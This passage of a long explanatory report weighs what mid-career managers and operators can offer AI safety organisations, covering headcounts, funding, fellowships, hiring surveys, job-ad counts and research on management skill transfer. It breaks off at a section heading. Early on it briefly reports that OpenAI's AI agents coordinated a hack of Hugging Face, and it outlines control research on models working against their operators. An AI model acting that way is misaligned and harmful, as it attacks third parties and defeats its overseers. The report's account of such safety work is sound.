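# What people with mid-career business experience can contribute to AI safety and governance

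## The AI safety field and its jobs

AI safety is the work of reducing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field worry about harms ranging from systems escaping their developers' control to criminals using a capable model to build a weapon. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked on this full time in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The organisations they work for need people to hire and manage staff, keep the accounts and decide what to stop doing. People who have spent years in ordinary companies know how to do these things, but it is harder to say how much of their experience carries over to AI safety.

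Mid-career business experience means several years of responsibility for staff, budgets, customers or products. It covers people management, operations, finance, management consulting, product management (deciding what a company builds and in what order), sales, and founding a company. Experience differs between these backgrounds. For example, a consultant may never have managed a permanent team, and a finance director may never have sold anything.

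### The work and the employers

Technical alignment work starts from a problem in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025): AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them and harm people in the process. Researchers and engineers try to make systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Some look for better ways to train models. Others trace which computations inside a model produce which behaviour, a line of research called interpretability. Evaluators set a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or a habit of deceiving its users. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its operators and ask what monitoring and restrictions would stop it from doing damage anyway. Most days this looks like software research, with code to write and experiments to run. Occasionally it looks more like accident investigation.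 Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions that the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, helped to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder; until November 2025 its name was Open Philanthropy.)

Governance work concerns the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that constrain how people build and use AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field, includes in this category legal research, policy-relevant technical research, lobbying, compliance, writing internal policies at AI companies, and getting parties who disagree to cooperate. Much of the work has to be done in a particular place, usually Washington or Brussels, and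 some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. Its author had been around the field for only four months and was more uncertain about governance than about any other part of it, because governance organisations publish so little about whom they need.

Some of the larger technical teams are at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, also do technical work, as do university groups. Some companies sell safety products, including Goodfire, which works on interpretability, and Gray Swan, which works on protecting models from attack. Think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology do governance research. Government bodies include Britain's AI Security Institute, the United States' Center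 for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union's AI Office. Funders employ people to choose grants. Other organisations exist to bring people into the field, including BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and MATS, which runs a research fellowship.

### How many people work in the field

The most detailed public tally of the AI safety workforce, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Roughly 600 do technical work at 70 listed organisations, and 500 do non-technical work at 45. The person who compiled it found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites and estimated how many staff at each one worked on safety. Their estimate for 2022 was 400.

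The tally is rough. It includes Apart Research, which organises research sprints, twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that his group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the tally left out academics who do safety research under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. The tally seems to overcount the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member guessed that only a quarter of the 25 people listed did relevant work.

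In this tally, "non-technical" means policy, governance research and advocacy. The list has no entry for BlueDot Impact or for 80,000 Hours, which had 50 staff according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025. So the figure of 500 doesn't show how many managers and operators the field employs.

A second estimate, from spring 2026, gives "a few thousand" researchers and a few hundred people in non-research roles. It comes without a list or a method, from people who had reason to stress the gap because they were announcing a training programme for non-researchers. It also divides the field differently, for example by counting policy analysts as researchers when the first estimate counts them as non-technical workers, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly.

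80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 alumni of BlueDot's courses work full-time in AI safety, which also suggests that 1,100 is too low or that people mean different things by an AI safety job. If 1,100 were the full count, almost everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that nobody has published a reasonably reliable headcount for 2026. The figure of 1,100 looks like a minimum for 2025, and the low thousands seems a fair guess for late 2026, with perhaps a few hundred people in management, operations and similar jobs.

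Most of the employers are tiny. More than half of the 70 technical organisations in the 2025 tally had five staff or fewer. An experienced manager who joins one will find no personnel department or finance team, and may well be the first person there with management experience.

### Who pays

AI companies pay their own safety teams and governments pay theirs. The nonprofits depend largely on donations, and one funder supplies most of those. Coefficient Giving spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, which they give away through their foundation, Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small grantmaking platform, puts Coefficient's giving to AI safety in 2025 at $409 million. That is about 72% of all the 2025 giving in the digest. The largest funders, as of 1 November 2026, were these:

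| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |

On these numbers, Coefficient's share falls to about 54% in 2026, but much of the fall comes from including the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the Foundation, Coefficient's share is about 62%. The Foundation had still not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience, a programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The field would also look more concentrated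 if counted by donor rather than by organisation, because Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

Because the field depends on one donor, a project that Coefficient Giving declines has few other sources of funding. Coefficient acknowledges this concentration and wants other donors to correct its blind spots. It also reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any single source.

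Funding for AI safety has already risen steeply. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Redwood Research, which had ten staff in the 2025 tally, stands to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million grant over three years. BlueDot grew from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year, according to Manifund. Such fast growth creates work for managers. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review from August 2026, links the new money directly to vacancies for chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers.

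So far the increase has come mostly from long-standing donors giving faster. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Large new donations are expected to come from Anthropic, which has now listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. In a May 2026 hiring notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving team leader wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety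 and governance within several years.

That forecast comes from someone recruiting people to spend the money, and there are good reasons to discount it. The value of the pledges depends on Anthropic's share price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put them at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and global health and animal welfare charities are courting the same donors. The money also raises concerns about independence, because some of the nonprofits that might receive it would review Anthropic's safety claims. Transformer quotes critics who expect donors from the industry to avoid groups that want to slow it down. A business person considering a move should probably treat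 the growth of 2026 as real and further growth as likely but uncertain in its timing.

### How the field trains people

AI safety grew out of research communities and still recruits as they do. The usual way in is a fellowship, a fixed-term and usually paid programme in which a newcomer works under a mentor. An aspiring researcher typically takes an introductory course from BlueDot, learns the engineering at the ARENA bootcamp, does a part-time project through SPAR, and then applies to MATS. Governance has its own programmes, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies roughly 15 to 20 of them. It also reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on its author's own count.

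The same review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, compared with about 300 people heading into other kinds of work. 80,000 Hours gives a rounded figure of 2,000 for research and attributes the comparison to Kairos and Constellation, two fieldbuilding organisations that run programmes for non-researchers. Nobody has checked the comparison independently, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were well off.

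The research figure implies that the programmes may turn out more people in one year than were counted in the entire field in 2025. Some of the discrepancy must be double counting, because one person can go through several programmes before getting a job. Some fellows also leave the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is among the most prestigious programmes, and according to the review, fellowships as a whole probably do no better.

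Even programmes with another purpose tend to lead people into research. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship for students who organise university AI safety groups, work that involves recruiting, events and persuasion. According to 80,000 Hours, most participants so far have gone on to pursue research. As a result, the field has many young researchers, few people who have ever managed anyone, and a standard credential that a 40-year-old operations director has little chance of earning.

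### Job names and the words employers use

"Generalist" is the field's word for people in non-research roles such as operations, programme management, recruiting and organisation-building. It can mislead outsiders, because a recruiter with fifteen years' practice is a specialist anywhere else. The main job titles are these:

- Operations staff keep an organisation running. Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager* (2026), an advertisement from a research group of 15 people, covers finance, human resources, office management, IT, compliance and events in a single post. At 80,000 Hours operations is the largest team, with 15 of the 50 staff.
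- A chief operating officer or head of operations leads that work and builds the systems that let an organisation grow.
- A chief of staff takes over part of a leader's work so that the leader can do more of what only he or she can do.
- A programme manager runs a fellowship, course or series of events from planning to evaluation.
- A research manager plans, unblocks and reviews researchers' work, without necessarily setting its scientific direction.
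- A grantmaker finds, assesses and sometimes helps to create the projects that a funder pays for.
- Fieldbuilders enlarge or improve the field itself, through fellowships, events, career advice and the like. The term overlaps with several of the others.

Employers divide operations into two kinds. Hard operations are specialist functions such as payroll, accounting and legal work, and an organisation can hire a good accountant who has never thought about AI. Soft operations include programme management and talent management, where employers say that a newcomer needs to understand the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that almost every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with AI safety, whereas many in a larger one do not. This is because small organisations often combine both kinds of work in one job, as in Forethought's advertisement for someone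 to handle the accounts and run events.

Employers call that familiarity "context". It means working knowledge of the field's arguments, organisations and disagreements, such as who thinks what, which projects failed and why two groups with similar names do not work together. "Mission alignment" means commitment to the organisation's purpose. Employers often ask for both in job advertisements, and applicants confuse them, but a person can easily have one without the other. A sales director who has worried about AI risk for a year may be strongly aligned and have almost no context. Reading and conversation can supply the missing context. A lack of commitment is harder to fix and harder for an interviewer to detect, which helps to explain why employers look for signs such as volunteering or attendance at events.

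People disagree about how much context AI safety jobs need. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that fieldbuilders rely on tacit knowledge that nobody can bring from another field, and that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. When one reader doubted this, the author conceded that such people exist but replied that employers have no obvious way to reach them, since they share no professional community and probably don't have "fieldbuilding" in their job titles. That is a much weaker claim, and it describes a recruiting problem, which businesses have long experience with. Another reader rejected even the weaker claim, writing that environmental, labour, voter registration and other movements have tens of thousands of people in such roles, many of them in networks that an employer can find on LinkedIn. This reader suggested that AI safety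 organisations were perhaps looking in the wrong places.

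## What hiring surveys and job advertisements show

Most of the evidence about whom AI safety organisations want to hire comes from asking them. Since 2024, several groups have surveyed or interviewed the people who run these organisations, and one analyst has counted the skills that employers asked for in three years of job advertisements. There is fairly good evidence that employers want more managers and operators, weaker evidence that such people are scarce, and hardly any evidence that business experience is enough by itself.

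### What employers said in 2024 and 2025

MATS has repeatedly asked what kinds of people the field needs, to help it decide what kind of researcher to train. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (the first name is a forum username) interviewed 31 people for it, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The project began as a check on the common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders. The interviewers found this roughly true of mid-sized organisations, although even these often needed someone good with people more than someone with new ideas.

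"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" sorts the people who work on these teams into three types. A Connector links theory to experiment and comes up with original lines of research. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and learns from each one what to try next. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is better at managing people, running projects and communicating. The Amplifier comes closest to a person with a business background, though an Amplifier needs some technical ability that many managers don't have.

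Demand for Amplifiers depended on the size of the organisation. Those with fewer than ten staff seldom wanted one, because they were short of money and their founders could usually manage a handful of people themselves. The need became strong at around 20 staff. Organisations with between 10 and 30 people ranked Amplifiers above Iterators, while safety teams at the large AI companies ranked them below. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the finding about large companies, because the team had recently described managers as its most important hire. One of the interviewers replied that each manager allows a team to hire five to ten more people, so a team can need managers badly without needing many of them. Many interviewees had asked for something like fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

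On supply, yams and colleagues reported that amplifiers were plentiful in the general labour market and that organisations often successfully hired ones with little previous exposure to AI safety. Yet too few were arriving to meet demand. If both findings are right, the reason could be that employers recruit in the wrong places, pay too little or hesitate over outsiders, but not that the world has too few good managers.

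A reader pointed out that asking organisations about their hiring needs only reaches those that already exist. He wrote that asking them how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The same limit applies to measuring the need for founders.

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work, and it describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts. The main complaint this time was that organisations had too few senior people to supervise junior ones. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially for people who could run projects across several organisations or turn technical findings into policy. Some large, established organisations had work for more staff and the capacity to take them on, but couldn't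 get the posts approved internally. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the interviewer said nobody had formally checked, but his impression was that they were "directionally correct, but subject to change". Employers' predictions of their own needs have therefore not yet been properly tested.

Between the two rounds of interviews, in 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, these employers struggled to find great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. The summary doesn't include the number of leaders who mentioned each group, the names of the organisations, or the response rate.

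Several respondents to the same survey said that one to three years of relevant experience, together with an introductory course or a fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. Barnes concluded that nobody needs ten years of experience to contribute. This fits poorly with the idea that the field badly needs experienced managers.

### Stronger claims in 2026

By August 2026 the idea of a shortage of senior managers had become much more prominent. In its review of careers in scaling organisations, 80,000 Hours says that two surveys, "one by us and another by a grantmaker", found that organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme manager. The review gives no name, date or sample size for either survey.

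The first is probably the survey of 38 leaders that *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) calls "our 2025 AI safety talent survey". But of the senior jobs in the review, that survey's published summary mentions only chief of staff, which it lists alongside Mandarin speakers and European citizens. Either the review draws on answers that 80,000 Hours has not published, or it refers to a newer survey. The grantmaker's survey doesn't appear to be public. Outsiders can't check how the questions were worded or whether the two samples overlap, so the reported agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it seems.

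In April 2026, two fieldbuilding organisations that were launching a three-month residency for generalists wrote that research vacancies tend to attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom between zero and five are qualified. They based this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They didn't say how many vacancies the figures cover.

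To count as "qualified", an applicant needed context on the field as well as strong mission alignment and general competence, so an experienced operations director who was new to the field would not count. The figure therefore reflects how many applicants come from in or near the field at least as much as how many could do the job. The two organisations made an exception for hard operations, and for the remaining jobs they proposed training ambitious junior people.

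A smaller study from the same spring approached about 20 organisations and collected eight accounts, mostly from fieldbuilding and governance groups. Seven were interviews, two of them with the same person, and one was a written reply. Open hiring rounds had disappointed several participants. One participant, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half of the roles they handled in a year were close to operations. Several wanted senior people who had worked in business, government or other sectors and could deal credibly with those sectors.

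One participant, the leader of a small, established research organisation, disagreed, saying that hiring generalists was not among its main challenges and that a referral had solved its latest difficulty in operations. The study's explanation is that organisations with good networks don't notice the shortage because they can hire through referrals. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because even a filled vacancy is then compatible with a shortage. The two researchers were themselves trying to move into such jobs, and they acknowledged that they had initially favoured a new fellowship as the solution.

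A reader who runs a career bootcamp responded that they were surprised to hear of a shortage of experienced generalists, because the bootcamp attracts relatively large numbers of them, many interested in AI safety. The reader asked for an introduction to the employers. If the employers and the candidates both exist, at least part of the problem is that they don't know about each other.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. Its four example profiles cover engineering, research, communications and policy, but not operations or general management. The page is evidence that small organisations want people who need little supervision, whatever their profession.

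Almost everyone who reports a shortage has some stake in it. MATS trains researchers and raises money to do so. BlueDot's page ends by recommending BlueDot's course. 80,000 Hours offers career advice to the people it says are in demand. The sources also draw on one another. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports a lack of research managers, executives and founders, but it mainly passes on the views of Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and worked on both rounds of its interviews. The field is also small enough that the same few dozen leaders probably appear in several samples.

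The claims may still be true. People who run training programmes talk to more employers than anyone else, and some of what they report goes against their interests. When MATS says that employers can't absorb the junior researchers who want to join them, that is a problem for its own graduates, so the finding deserves more trust than a claim that justifies a new programme.

### What employers asked for in 3,654 advertisements

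Job advertisements offer a check on interviews, because an employer who pays for a post shows more commitment than one who tells an interviewer they would like to have it. The largest analysis covers 3,654 AI safety and security posts that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. The posts came from 540 organisations, but Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute together accounted for about an eighth of the posts.

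Each post on the board has one or more tags for the main skills involved, and the analyst counted the tags. The analyst looked separately at 349 leadership posts, meaning those with words such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" or "Founder" in the title.

| Skill tag | All posts | Leadership posts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
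| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |
| Strategy | 12.2% | 27.2% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many posts have two or three tags. The operations figures are somewhat too high because the board had no separate tag for strategy until mid-2024. A rough correction brings operations down to about 15% of all posts. The strategy figure in the first column covers only posts since June 2024.

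About a fifth of leadership posts are tagged with both management and operations, the most common pair. There are fewer openings for people with a narrower specialism. Only 43 posts in three years had a finance tag, roughly one a month across 540 organisations, and 27 of these also had an operations tag, so a finance director would often have to run other things too. Of the 645 posts at AI companies, 42 had an operations tag, while nearly half had one for information security. These figures undercount operations jobs at AI companies, because the board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers important for reducing risk and so omits most ordinary business jobs at a company like Anthropic.

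The table shows what employers want, but not how easily they can get it. If one organisation receives 500 strong applications for a research post and fills it in three weeks, while another searches for a chief operating officer for a year, each advertisement still counts once. A large share of vacancies in one type of role therefore does not necessarily mean that candidates are scarce. Identifying a shortage requires comparing the number of posts with the number of people able and willing to take them, and the job board has no data on applicants.

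The count also leaves out jobs that organisations fill through private searches, and the analyst suspects that senior posts are especially likely to be missing for this reason. It may include other jobs twice, because an employer who fails to fill a post may advertise it again. Nobody knows whether more jobs are missing or counted twice.

A missing tag is also weak evidence that a post doesn't require a skill, because the tags cover only the most prominent skills. Nearly half of the leadership posts have no management tag, although a director or head of department almost always manages somebody. As the analyst recognises, the low figure for research therefore cannot establish that leaders do well without technical knowledge. The analyst nevertheless concludes that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach, and that the field has little need to attract lawyers and finance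 specialists. The first conclusion may be right, but it requires evidence about how well different leaders perform. The second requires evidence about how many lawyers and finance specialists are already available.

The analysis does show that the board carried 512 posts with a management tag in three years, or about 170 a year. That is a lot for a field with at most a few thousand workers, even though many of the posts were at governments, universities and large companies rather than nonprofits.

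A second count, the *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), is much smaller but avoids the job board's selection because it includes all 69 posts open in the hiring systems of eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as chief of staff or director, and only 6% were clearly open to beginners. Only 11 of the advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

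In a count taken on a single day, a vacancy that stays open for six months is much more likely to appear than one that closes after two weeks. The high share of senior titles could therefore mean that these organisations mostly hire senior people, or that they hire at all levels but take longer to fill senior roles. Repeating the count every week would be an easy way to find out, since it would show how long each vacancy stayed open.

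### Is there a shortage?

Economists are usually sceptical when an industry complains of a shortage, because an employer that cannot find staff can raise pay, train people or lower its requirements. When AI safety organisations report trouble hiring managers and operators, there are at least four possible explanations, and each would show up differently in an organisation's hiring records.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
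|---|---|
| Too few capable applicants | Posts stay open for months. Even an independent assessor finds few applicants who could do the job, and higher pay attracts few more. |
| Requirements stricter than the job needs | Posts stay open although experienced people apply. Staff hired with less knowledge of AI safety perform as well after a year. |
| Poor pay or terms | Finalists turn down offers, or suitable people never apply. Better pay shortens the search. |
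| Too little capacity to absorb staff | Organisations have money but advertise few posts, and leaders limit hiring because they cannot supervise more people. |

The published surveys don't report how long roles took to fill, how many candidates refused offers, or how the pay on offer compared with what candidates earned before. The only evidence is anecdotes and arguments, which are stronger for some of the explanations than for others.

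A shortage of capable people seems the least convincing explanation. Hundreds of people apply for a typical generalist post, the bootcamp organiser had more than enough experienced candidates, and the 2024 interviewers thought the wider labour market had plenty of Amplifiers. A shortage may still explain the difficulty of filling particular jobs. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than good researchers because fewer candidates were interested in the work.

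The argument about requirements is more heated. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why strong candidates still couldn't find jobs if the problems were so urgent. Barnes answered that applicants with great credentials often lack the knowledge of the field that a role requires, and that organisations often lack the management capacity to take on more people. Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants naturally picks the one who needs the least training, and that being able to do so is a sign that candidates are plentiful. By contrast, technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic hired in large numbers and trained people who didn't quite fit.

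The comparison with technology companies is not entirely fair. Another participant in the debate observed that a company the size of Google, which had almost 50,000 employees in 2013, can take risks on individual hires that a nonprofit with eight staff cannot. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued instead that bad hires are a normal part of doing business and that fear of them favours people the recruiter already knows.

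Nick also overlooks that employers may have plenty of experienced applicants and plenty of committed ones, but too few who are both. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, whose author interviewed five senior operations professionals, describes a market in which junior people are committed and senior people are not. If a chief operating officer must have both experience and a good understanding of AI safety, such a market will have too few qualified candidates no matter how many people apply.

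The main question is whether the job needs both senior professional experience and knowledge of AI safety. 80,000 Hours argues that it does, because senior staff make decisions that depend on unusual beliefs. For example, an organisation that expects AI to transform the world within a few years may sensibly spend its reserves faster than an ordinary charity would. But one organisation in the study of eight accounts hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made a large difference. A reader of that study doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. Neither one success nor the reader's intuition can settle the question, but an organisation could help answer it by comparing the performance reviews of outsiders and insiders in similar jobs.

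Employers say that they want both experience and knowledge of the field, but when they can't have both, many give up the experience. 80,000 Hours reports that many have chosen to train and promote junior staff who understand the organisation rather than hire experienced people from outside. One expert would give up several years of management experience for a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. This is probably the best evidence against reading the surveys as showing demand for business experience as such.

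The surveys contain little about pay, which is a more awkward subject for employers. BlueDot acknowledges that small AI safety organisations cannot match the salaries of big technology companies. 80,000 Hours says that salaries have risen and are often good by nonprofit standards, but that experienced people may earn more elsewhere. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, which grew out of interviews with senior people in AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and reliable), argues that large foundations and investors already know how to attract senior staff. They offer jobs that are secure for several years, real power to make decisions, and competitive pay, but the organisations they fund regularly struggle to offer any of these.

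If that is right, funders could remove some of the shortage by paying for managers. A critic of the study of eight accounts suggested looking at the field's total spending on each kind of role, rather than asking leaders about their current problems. This is a good suggestion, because spending would show how much employers are willing to pay for a manager.

The evidence that organisations lack the capacity to absorb staff is strongest for junior researchers, because MATS's interviewees described the problem directly. If an organisation can't grow because nobody has time to supervise new people, hiring an experienced manager would help, and Nick asked why funders weren't spending more on middle management and training. But someone has to recruit and brief the manager, and this usually falls to the same overworked leader. The large organisations that couldn't get posts approved have a different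 problem, which no applicant can solve.

The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker still. Kidd believes that the field lacks them, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of this, only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information. Its author knew of no incubator that had published anything about a shortage of promising founders, and thought there might be enough potential founders but too little support for them. The evidence that existing organisations lack leaders is almost as thin. The author had heard of a few organisations that had struggled for a long time to find a leader. Such cases may be undercounted, because a researcher sometimes takes over out of a sense of duty, which hides the vacancy.

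A fair number of AI safety organisations probably have trouble finding experienced managers and operators who also know the field, on the pay and terms they offer. The evidence that they are short of experienced managers in general is much weaker. The number of jobs is also modest. The 80,000 Hours board listed more than 300 AI safety roles in September 2025. If 14% of them involved management, as in the three-year analysis, about 40 such posts were open at once, spread over companies, governments and nonprofits in several countries. Even if every one of those posts were hard to fill and worth filling, most of the experienced people who applied would still be turned down.

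## How far management skill transfers between industries

AI safety organisations have hardly measured how well managers from other industries perform. Researchers have studied the question in textile mills, service companies, start-ups and large American corporations. They have found that ordinary management practices raise output in many settings, but that successful managers often fail to repeat their success after a move.

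### General, specific and task-specific skill

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker developed human capital theory, which treats skill as an investment that makes a worker more productive later. The theory distinguishes general skill, such as reading a balance sheet, from specific skill. General skill is useful to almost any employer. Firm-specific skill, such as knowing which director must hear about a problem before a meeting, is useful only at the firm where the worker acquired it. Industry-specific skill lies between the two. A manager who knows how drug regulators think can use that knowledge at a rival drug company but not at a supermarket.

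*How general is human capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) added a fourth kind, task-specific skill. People build it by doing a task, and it keeps its value in any occupation that uses a similar mix of tasks. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps more of it than one who becomes a baker. Both would keep all their skill if it were entirely general, and none if it were tied to the occupation.

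To measure the similarity of occupations, Gathmann and Schönberg used German surveys that asked workers which of 19 tasks they performed. Each of 64 occupations then became a list of 19 numbers, one for the share of its workers who did each task. For example, 91% of teachers taught or trained others, compared with 34% of bakers. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two occupations, the distance between them is:

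distance = 1 − Σ(aⱼ × bⱼ) / √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)

The numerator is large when both occupations rely on the same tasks. The denominator adjusts for the size of the numbers, so only the mix of tasks matters. A distance of 0 means the same mix, and 1 means no tasks in common. The average distance between German occupations was 0.24. Printers and paper-mill workers had almost the same mix, with a distance of 0.002, while bankers and unskilled construction workers were furthest apart.

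The economists combined these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 workers between 1975 and 2001. People who changed occupation tended to choose a similar one, especially later in their careers. In a 2008 draft, Gathmann and Schönberg estimated that pay fell by 12% for workers who lost their jobs and found work in a similar occupation, and by almost three times as much for those who had to move to a very distant one. Among graduates, pay in the old occupation helped to predict pay in a similar new one, but was almost no help in predicting pay after the most distant moves. The published paper attributes up to 52% of wage growth to task-specific skill.

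A list of tasks is a better guide to transfer than a job title, because two people called "director" may do quite different work, while a school administrator and a hotel manager may do much the same things. The surveys also showed that tasks within the same occupation vary little between industries, which is encouraging for an operations manager who wants to leave retail.

The study is less encouraging for someone who wants to manage researchers, because the surveys put organising, coordinating and managing personnel into a single category. About 30% of bakers said they did this kind of work. By this measure, supervising an apprentice in a bakery is the same task as supervising a physicist. The study also covers only men in West Germany, and the records cap the pay of high earners, including nearly a quarter of graduates, so it is least informative about senior managers. It measures what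 employers paid people, which is only a rough guide to how well they did the job.

### Management practices and good supervisors

The best evidence that management methods transfer comes from an experiment in India. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) studied 28 plants belonging to 17 firms that wove cotton fabric. A global consulting company diagnosed problems at every plant, then gave randomly chosen plants free help in acting on the diagnosis. The other plants served as a control group.

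Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consulting cost $75,000 per treatment plant, half the usual price. Firms that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined roles. So a newcomer who writes a good report on an organisation's problems may change very little without staying to help fix them.

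J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* gives lack of information as the most likely reason the firms hadn't done these things already, though it calls the evidence speculative. Managers often didn't know that practices such as daily factory meetings existed. They knew about simpler ones, such as counting defects, but apparently doubted that these would be profitable. If some AI safety organisations are in the same position, even basic business knowledge could help them a lot. But nobody has surveyed their management practices in this way, and an organisation that already runs well has less to gain.

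Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices but still used considerably more of them than the control plants. Two of the most common explanations were that managers had left and directors lacked time. Practices had often spread to other plants in the same firm but seldom to other firms.

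Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, collected data on management practices at more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries and used it to compare two theories. The first is that good management works like a technology, so more of it helps nearly any firm. The second is that no style is better on average, and each firm needs the one that suits its circumstances. They found some support for the second theory, but it explained only part of the pattern. This suggests that a broad set of practices is useful in most firms, with some adjustment to each firm's circumstances.

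Practices are only part of what a manager contributes. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) estimated how much difference an individual boss makes, using daily output figures for 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large service company where a computer timed each customer transaction. Workers changed bosses two or three times a year, often because of a new shift or a gap in another team, so the economists could compare the same worker under different bosses. Their tests suggested that workers were matched with bosses almost at random.

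Lazear and colleagues found that replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. A boss who was one standard deviation better than average added only about half a transaction an hour per worker, when the average worker handled about ten, but the total gain was large because it reached the whole team. About a quarter of a boss's effect remained a year after a worker moved to another boss, which suggests that bosses taught workers something as well as motivating them. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave the company.

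However, all of these bosses worked for one company and supervised one kind of work. The study shows that some supervisors are much better than others, but it does not show that a good supervisor would still be good in another industry.

### What happens when leaders move

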